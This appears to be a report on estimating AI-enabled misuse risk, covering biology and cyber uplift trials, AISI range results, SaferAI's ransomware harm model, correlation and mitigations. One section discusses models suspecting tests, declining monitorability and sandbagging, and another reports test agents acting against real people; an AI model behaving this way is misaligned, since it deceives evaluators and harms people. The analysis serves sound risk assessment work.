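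Isolated tasks test whether a model can apply knowledge as well as recall it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers biology tasks that also require software skills, and the leading models already match or exceed human experts on them. *ABC-Bench* also reports a laboratory test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that a robot used to assemble DNA successfully. This is good evidence about one step, but an analyst would still need to know whether someone could obtain the materials, notice a failed experiment and carry the work through to the end.

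The latest range results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than an earlier AISI range and no intentional way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

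Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least about 78% on this range, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). More runs would give a more precise success rate for the range but wouldn't show how closely it resembles a hospital. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, that a set-up error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its safeguards. The 78% therefore applies only to the step in which a model without safeguards attacks a network that nobody is defending in real time. The analyst has to estimate separately whether defenders would notice the attack and whether the gang could get past the safeguards.

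Even so, the result is strong enough to change estimates. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Any scenario in which a skilled human must guide the AI system through such a network now needs a second version in which the system works alone.

Tests can also reveal branches missing from the risk model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. For the hospital, this suggests a separate scenario in which staff don't fully clean up after one attack and a second attacker benefits. The RAND researchers also want tests with active defenders, because isolated challenges may be close to saturation, when nearly every new model passes.

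Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming, including tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring. These precautions are clearly necessary, but an agent that fails under them may have lacked a tool that a criminal would give it, so the analyst should record the restrictions next to the result.

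Incident records describe real attackers and victims, but they are difficult to use. Jackson and colleagues report that the records often show that an incident occurred but not which tools the attacker used, and that common databases of software flaws don't record whether AI contributed. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, analysts will also find it harder to observe attacks without AI to use as a baseline. Trials with recruited participants may then become the only way to measure uplift.

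### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers. Participants received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

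The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, full participants only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

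The trial did not detect a significant benefit on the main outcome, but this does not show that there was none. The interval includes both a fall in success of three quarters and a rise of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

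A statistical model that combined all five tasks after the fact estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, it estimated a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be a mistake to apply 1.42 to each of three laboratory steps and conclude that AI makes the whole sequence 2.9 times as likely to succeed.

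The detailed records are more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, and its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Someone with eight months instead of eight weeks might use that advantage to finish the product, although the trial could not test this.

The trial provides two useful inputs for a risk model of mid-2025 systems: a baseline of roughly 7% for novices without AI, which METR says had been a major point of disagreement, and a range for the uplift on laboratory steps. It is much less informative about the rest of the scenario, because the team provided a working laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also did not test trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

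### What it implies for later AI systems

Whether the result still holds for newer models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practical skill, improved written advice would help only a little, but if the models gave them bad advice, better models could help a lot.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied set before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, only some of them right, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in the laboratory. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did.

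That raises the estimated success rate of the hands-on step from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and the researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

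Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult. However, very few people in either group completed every task.

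Risk modellers can reasonably keep the trial's baseline, treat its uplift figure as specific to mid-2025, and raise the estimate most for steps that depend on computation or written advice. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the reanalysis is right, those figures may be too low.

### Newer trials

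No newer trial settles the matter, partly because each one measures a different quantity. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted three complete attack sequences between September 2025 and January 2026. The effects of AI on completion were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder sequences, so completion rates on those sequences reveal little about whether AI helped.

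On the easiest sequence, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. AI helped novices most at the start, where it gave them basic skills and perhaps the motivation to continue. If that pattern is real, a risk model should raise its estimate of how many people attempt attacks, as well as its estimate of their chance of success at each step. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating future measurements on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

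In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so the trial measured models with their safeguards working. Hong and colleagues measured models without safety classifiers. Subtracting the effect of refusals from an uplift figure in Aguirre and colleagues would therefore count the same safeguard twice. The trial's models are also older than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

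For digital work in biology, the measured effect is much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a set of computer-based tasks. A risk model should therefore use separate uplift estimates for planning and laboratory steps. But the ratio does not apply to every planning step. If novices already complete a step more than 24% of the time, AI cannot make them 4.16 times as likely to complete it, because the result would exceed 100%.

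Developers also run smaller trials before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, another developer's model. For the release decision, this comparison shows only how much Beam adds to what people can already get. If the two groups did equally well, Beam might still be much more helpful than the internet alone. The trial also had no laboratory component, so it could not show whether any of the plans would work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

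Timing constrains all such work. METR says that the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but took four people over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. METR therefore proposes running benchmarks on every model and a trial perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmark results mean. It restricts this proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still hosts.

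### Saturated tests, suspicion and deliberate failure

A saturated benchmark shows only the minimum level of a model's ability, but an argument that the model is safe needs an upper limit. AISI encountered a version of this problem when it estimated how long a hacking task AI models can complete, measured in human working time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute limited how much text a model could process on each task, because success rates would otherwise have been too high for reliable estimates. The published figure depends partly on that limit, and an attacker may be able to let a model process more text. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one helps only if the new test still measures the relevant step in the risk scenario.

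AI models may also suspect they are being tested. This matters most for tests of tendencies, such as whether a model breaks rules to finish a task. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this check may be getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining in AISI's pre-release tests.

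A model might even fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Success is still good evidence of ability, but this possibility makes failure weaker evidence of inability. In the invented phishing example, a negative trial result lowered the estimate from 30% to 13%. If a capable model would hide its ability half of the time, the same result would lower the estimate only to 22%. A developer who had planned to do without a safeguard if the estimate fell below 15% would then need to keep it.

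Nobody knows how often a model hides its ability, so the analyst should try several figures. If the release looks acceptable only when the figure is close to zero, the developer needs separate evidence that the evaluation measured the model's full ability. For example, it can train a copy of the model specifically to succeed at the task and check whether the score rises sharply.

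## Estimating likelihood and harm

A good test narrows the uncertainty about one step of a scenario. To estimate harm in money or deaths, the analyst also needs figures for every other step, for how often attackers try, and for the damage each successful attack does.

### The formula and a running example

For harm that comes from repeated attacks, the basic formula is:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

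"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so it is not a forecast for any one of them. An attack succeeds only if every step does, which makes the probability of success a product as well:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to the attacks that got through the earlier steps.

Here is the formula applied to the ransomware attack on hospitals. All the figures are invented and replace the 10% used in the fault tree example.

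| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| An employee gives away a password | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The group enters the network, given the password | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Its program encrypts the records undetected, given entry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The backups fail, given encryption | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Probability of success** | 0.06 | 0.096 |
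| **Successful attacks per year** | 120 | about 346 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Expected annual damage** | $24 million | about $69.1 million |

The uplift is about $45.1 million a year. There are 20% more groups, each group makes 50% more attempts, and two of the four steps become somewhat easier, which makes each attempt 1.6 times as likely to succeed. Each change is modest alone, but together they multiply the expected annual harm by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.88.

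Murray and colleagues call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and the increase in their chance of success "efficacy uplift". In the example, these are factors of 1.8 and 1.6. Volume uplift alone would add $19.2 million and efficacy uplift alone $14.4 million. The other $11.5 million of the uplift arises because the additional attacks also succeed more often. Calculating the two effects separately and adding them would miss this amount, about a quarter of the total uplift.

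The formula gives an average only if the inputs are averages, and people asked for one figure tend to give the most likely value instead. For damage, the two can be far apart. Suppose one successful attack in a thousand hits a large hospital group and costs $50 million. The most likely damage is still $200,000, but the average rises to about $250,000, and the expected annual damage with AI rises to about $86 million. The chance of at least one such attack in a year rises from about 11% without AI to 29% with it, and some decision-makers would care more about that change than about the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own work. They asked for average damage, which experts find hard to judge when rare catastrophes make up much of it, and they think modelling the extremes separately would probably be more accurate.

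### How SaferAI estimated a real scenario

SaferAI's researchers published the most detailed public attempt at such an estimate in December 2025. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into factors.
3. Estimate the factors without AI.
4. Pick measurable indicators, such as benchmarks.
5. Estimate how each factor changes with the indicator.
6. Combine the results.

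The team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, but human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them. In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million exploits a flaw in the public-facing software of a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

Criminals publish little about their operations, so even the number of gangs has to be estimated through a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", groups that use ransomware supplied by larger operators. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs with the right level of skill. Of those 200, 40% attack companies of this size. Of the gangs that do, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that group get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from one under less generous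 assumptions to forty under more generous ones.

The other factors come from industry surveys, government reports and an expert's review. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year. Nine uncertain steps give an attack a 6.4% chance of success, and the hardest are running malicious code (50%), getting in (60%) and moving through the network (65%). A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The result, with the damage rounded, is:

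10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team then checked whether this was plausible. The figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If every gang earned that much, the whole industry would collect about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the overall scale of the estimate but not the individual factors, since twice as many gangs making half as many attempts would give the same total.

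To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers. The experts estimated, for example, how likely the gang would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The team followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts first worked alone, then discussed their differences in a workshop, and then gave their final answers alone.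 Expert elicitation for this one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, which is too slow for many release decisions.

The experts' reasons are at least as useful as their estimates. Some argued that AI would make little difference to the number of gangs because the main barrier is getting a ransomware operator's trust. LockBit, once the largest operator, asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator by reusing old, freely available ransomware code. An analyst can investigate that disagreement, for example by counting attacks by gangs with no known operator. When estimating ransom payments, the experts disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

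The last step combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the results form a distribution of annual damage. The spread shows how unsure the experts are about average annual damage, not how much the damage would vary from one year to the next.

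### The estimates and their ranges

Murray and colleagues show the human experts' totals only in charts. The figures in the two AI columns below are their published estimates from AI-simulated experts. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th and 95th percentiles where available.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
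| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual damage | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

In the last two rows, the first column contains a different kind of figure from the others, so those rows don't show that AI made attacks less likely to succeed or added almost nothing to the damage. The $102 million is the product of the most likely values, whereas the $103 million is the most likely value of the simulated product. The two methods give very different results when the ranges are wide and lopsided. With the AI of late 2025, for instance, multiplying the most likely values of the steps gives a success rate of about 11%, or 4% if the victim's decision to pay counts as a step, while the most likely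 value in the simulation is 1.6%.

The study itself compares averages, and by that measure the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Between the two AI columns, the most likely damage nearly doubles and the low end of the range more than triples. The ranges are still very wide, and for late 2025 the top is about 200 times the bottom.

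Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. However, they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. When a quantity has a long upper tail, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the estimate for the typical case stays the same. At least part of the fall is therefore probably an artefact of how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

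The human experts' estimates were much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench. SaferAI's researchers suggest that BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic, so solving them is better evidence that an AI model could help in a real attack. They also note that the five tasks they chose from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty. The difference could also arise because they used BountyBench to estimate the number of gangs and attempts, which have no upper limit, while three of the five factors they estimated with Cybench were probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The results don't yet justify ignoring Cybench.

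For some factors, neither benchmark is a good indicator. The team used Cybench for ransom negotiations partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang can encrypt files. In such cases, the estimate depends mostly on the experts' general beliefs about AI and very little on the benchmark score.

These results have three other limitations. First, they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so they describe the risk before safeguards. Second, the late-2025 column is out of date as a description of attackers' tools, since newer models have broken into AISI's hardened network without human help. Third, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the study more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most.

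### AI-simulated experts

The nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could supply, so SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five specialists, including a malware engineer and a threat intelligence analyst. In each role, the model received the baseline figures, analysed what a benchmark task involved, and produced an estimate with a range. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

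*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives several reasons for using language models to estimate risk. The models have learned from academic papers, threat reports and technical documents, and have shown some skill at forecasting. People can inspect and challenge their written reasoning. The models are also cheap enough to use on many more risks than human panels could cover.

SaferAI compared human and simulated experts on the one scenario that both had estimated. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

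The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This may not show that they were right, because one AI model played all five roles and their opinions weren't independent. A second round of estimates didn't improve their answers, although discussion usually helps human panels. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too. They were about equally uncertain at every level of AI capability, while the humans became less certain as the capabilities went further beyond anything they had seen.

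Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. SaferAI also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's, as they perhaps should if they knew they were outliers. The correlation between the two averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

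Agreement with human experts is a weak test of simulated experts, because nobody knows whether the humans were right. Simulated experts seem good enough to produce a first draft of the step probabilities and to find human answers that need a second look. Analysts should not rely on them for quantities until they have a track record on questions with known answers, because the two groups disagree most about quantities and the formula sets no upper limit on them.

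### When the factors move together

The simplest way to use the formula is to treat all the factors as independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models do this, and that the assumption "is rarely justified". Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies.

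Dependence can arise between the events in a single attack. Suppose half of the hospitals have poor security and half have good security, with these invented probabilities:

| | Poor security | Good security |
|---|---|---|
| The encryption program runs undetected | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The backups fail | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Across all hospitals, the program runs undetected half of the time and the backups would fail 65% of the time. But 80% of the attacks that get past the detection software are at hospitals with poor security, so the backups fail in 80% of those attacks. The probability of both events is therefore 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, rather than the 0.325 given by multiplying 0.5 by 0.65. So the running example uses 0.8 for the backups. With 0.65, the damage without AI would come to $19.5 million a year instead of $24 million.

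A Bayesian network represents such relations in a diagram. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects, so here they would run from "security" to "detection" and "backups". Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. If an inspection shows that a hospital's backups are poor, the analyst can enter this, and the network will raise the probability that the hospital's detection software will miss an attack.

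The number of probabilities these networks need grows quickly as a variable gains causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with six causes needs 64. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Murray and colleagues use a simplified network in which each step depends only on the benchmark score and on whether the previous step succeeded. This is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not to answer other questions about how the steps are related.

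The errors in the estimates can also depend on each other. Nobody knows exactly how many attempts each group makes or how much damage each success does. If AI models turn out to be more useful to criminals than expected, both figures could be too low at once. The effect is easiest to calculate for log-normal factors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithms of two factors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the logarithm of their product has the standard deviation

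σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the product's 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times its median. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5 and the other factors are known. Taking the example's $69.1 million as the median gives:

| Correlation ρ | 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile of annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | $157 million |
| 0 (independent) | 3.2 | $221 million |
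| 0.5 | 4.2 | $287 million |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 5.2 | $358 million |

The median is the same in every row, so someone who looks only at the central estimate won't notice the effect of correlation. If the decision-maker wants the 95th percentile to stay below $300 million, whether the estimate meets that limit depends on whether independence is assumed. The mean is also 28% higher with full correlation than with independence. Correlation can also be negative, which would narrow the range. For example, groups that make more attempts may prepare each one less carefully.

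A copula is a function that links separate distributions into a joint one. It lets the analyst keep the experts' range for each factor and add an assumption about how the factors vary together. In principle this solves the problem, but it requires a correlation for every pair of factors. Hardly any data exist on these correlations, and experts find them harder to judge than the factors themselves.

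Correlations estimated one pair at a time may be impossible in combination. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, but an expert who considered each pair separately could easily say 0.3. The choice of copula also matters, because the common Gaussian type treats the most extreme values as almost independent, and analysts of catastrophes are interested in joint extremes. A more detailed model can therefore be less accurate than a simple one, and its errors are harder to find. Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher, gives a similar reason for leaving copulas out: they would put more burden on the experts, and badly estimated correlations might do more harm than good.

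SaferAI's method captures some of the dependence between factors. It ties several factors to the same benchmark score. Each round of sampling uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's high estimates are combined with each other rather than with other experts' lower ones. The method doesn't account for the possibility that a single expert is wrong about several factors in the same direction.

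As a quick precaution, the analyst can calculate the result twice, first treating the most uncertain factors as independent and then as fully correlated. If the decision is the same both times, the analyst can stop there. If it differs, the correlation between those few factors is worth investigating before any others.

### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

A more basic objection is that the multiplication may be unnecessary. In a public exchange about SaferAI's method, a commenter named Fabien asked Kryś whether it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the annual damage directly.

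Fabien mainly argued that an expert estimating the total can account for how people adapt, but a formula with fixed factors can't. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If hospitals start to lose a lot of money, they will improve their defences, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments might step in, and defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software.

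SaferAI's models hold defences fixed while AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and say that they could extend the models. Until they do, the results describe what attackers with better AI could do to companies that never respond. In the running example, a response from either side could easily change the conclusion. If hospitals improved their detection so that the encryption program ran undetected 35% of the time rather than 50%, the damage with AI would fall from $69.1 million to $48 million. If detection stayed at 50% but the profits attracted 200 groups rather than 120, the damage would rise to $115 million.

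Fabien also distrusted the agreement that comes from asking experts narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers have already settled that question by choosing the formula, so the published range would leave out what may be the largest source of uncertainty.

Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. He also cited older research on probability judgements in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, although he accepted that it might not apply to this kind of model. He argued that experts answering a broad question may have different scenarios in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. Even narrow questions cause some of this confusion. His other main point was that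 an estimate of total risk doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a developer needs to know to choose safeguards. He conceded that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and that multiplying the separate estimates might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain.

Another concern about decomposition is that splitting an event into many steps pushes the estimate down, which *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* discusses as the "multi-stage fallacy". One reason is that forecasters may not fully account for the earlier steps having already happened. An attacker who has got through five defences is probably skilled and facing a weak target, so the sixth step should be easier than for an average attacker. Small errors like this compound, so if experts understate the probability of each of nine steps by 10%, the product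 is 61% too low.

Other researchers have asked for an estimate of the total risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates are useful for judging how much the capabilities matter, but they don't show whether the specialists expected more people to try to cause an epidemic, more of them to succeed, or both.

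GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses both approaches to study worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The researchers built a risk model and asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. In that scenario, the respondents' median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The researchers conclude from both the model and the survey that worms which damage data could plausibly add billions of dollars in damage a year. However, the respondents could see an interim version of the report, so the survey is not an independent check on the model. The survey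 also dates from 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking ability.

An experiment could settle at least part of the dispute:

- Recruit a large group of comparable experts, give them all the same evidence, and assign them at random to estimate either the parts or the total.
- Use outcomes that somebody will later count, such as insured ransomware losses in each of twenty industries over the next year.
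- Score the whole distribution each expert gives, so that vague answers and overconfident ones both lose points.
- Repeat the experiment over several years, including at least one in which AI models improve sharply.

The last condition matters most because adaptation makes little difference in a quiet year, which would favour the multiplied estimates. If the direct estimates were clearly better when conditions changed, Fabien would be right about the total, but SaferAI's formula would still help show where the risk comes from. If the multiplied estimates did as well or better even then, there would be little reason to give up the additional detail. The experiment couldn't check the uplift, because nobody will observe the same year without AI.

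SaferAI hopes to use both approaches in future, and doing so already seems sensible. An analyst can ask experts to estimate the total first and then the parts, and show them any gap between their total and the one calculated from the parts. If the experts estimate $40 million for the hospital scenario and the formula gives $69.1 million, they may be assuming that hospitals will improve their defences, which the analyst can then add to the model, or they may have misunderstood one of the steps.

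### Numbers, bands or words

A numerical estimate isn't always justified. Touzet and colleagues distinguish quantitative estimates from qualitative ones, which use descriptive categories, and from semi-quantitative ones, which attach scores to such categories. Their example of a semi-quantitative method is the UK's National Risk Register, which places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. The banded risk levels of Wisakanto and colleagues are also semi-quantitative.

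For the hospital scenario with AI, the three forms might look like this:

| Form | Estimate | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a range | $69 million a year, with a 90% range of $22 million to $221 million | Adding scenarios, calculating uplift, subtracting the effect of a safeguard | Can look more precise than the evidence |
| Band | $10 million to $100 million a year | Ranking scenarios, comparing them with a limit at the edge of a band | Hides changes within the band |
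| Word | "High" | Drawing attention to the scenario | Different readers understand different amounts |

The band in this table also contains the $24 million of damage without AI, so a developer who used only bands would report that AI made no difference, although it nearly tripled the expected damage. Near the edge of a band, even a small rise from $99 million to $101 million looks like a step up to a new level.

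Bands work better for the final estimate than for the steps, which have to be multiplied together. Verbal ratings can't be multiplied, and multiplying bands widens the range. If an expert places each of four steps in a band whose top is three times its bottom, the highest possible product is 81 times the lowest.

Still, a range is better than a single number that the experts can't defend. For loss-of-control scenarios, the evidence may support only a written description of the pathway and a rough ranking. Putting a figure such as 2.3% on such a scenario would encourage people to use it in further calculations despite the weak evidence behind it.

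Where numbers are possible, the analyst should round only the final result. The range and the main assumptions belong in the same sentence as the headline figure, because readers often copy the figure alone. For the invented example, that sentence would be: "About $70 million a year, plausibly between $20 million and $220 million, if hospitals do not improve their defences and the model has no safeguards."

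## Choosing mitigations and estimating their effect

A mitigation might lower any of the factors in the formula that gave $69.1 million a year for the ransomware example. The hospital figures below are again invented.

### Where a measure can act

| Where it acts | Example | What changes in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI system | Identity checks before a customer can use the strongest hacking abilities | The share of attempts that use the model |
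| The system's answers | Training the model to refuse; filters on requests and answers | The success rates of the steps the model helps with |
| The number of attempts | Account bans; arrests | Groups, or attempts per group |
| A later step in the world | Detection software, backups | That step's probability, with or without AI |
| The size of the harm | Rehearsed plans for working on paper | Damage per success |

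The developer controls access to the model and how it answers, and can ban accounts. Most other mitigations are up to hospitals, police and governments. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction between a developer's safeguards, which increase the time an attacker must spend to get help from the model, and measures in society, which lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does.

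Measures in society also work against criminals who don't use AI. If hospitals improved their backups so that the backups failed 40% of the time instead of 80%, the annual damage with AI would fall from $69.1 million to $34.6 million, and the damage without AI from $24 million to $12 million. A filter on the model can't reduce the damage done without AI, because at best it returns attackers to what they could do without the model.

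### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step at which attackers often fail. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the analyst can give each step a share of the attack's total difficulty:

share of step i = −log pᵢ / (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ)

A step that never fails has a share of zero, because log 1 = 0.

| Step | Probability without AI | Share | Probability with AI | Share |
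|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee gives away a password | 0.3 | 43% | 0.4 | 39% |
| The group enters the network | 0.5 | 25% | 0.6 | 22% |
| Its program runs undetected | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 30% |
| The backups fail | 0.8 | 8% | 0.8 | 10% |

AI makes the first two steps easier, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in the third. That step becomes the second-largest obstacle, even though the hospitals' detection software has not improved.

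SaferAI's researchers made the same calculation for their scenario of ransomware against small companies. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on the victim's computers was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network. With the best AI of late 2025, the order was reversed. Getting in was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it became less important with an AI model that could solve both benchmarks. (The most likely baseline values had put movement through the network among the three hardest steps. The ranking here presumably differs because it uses the simulated distributions.)

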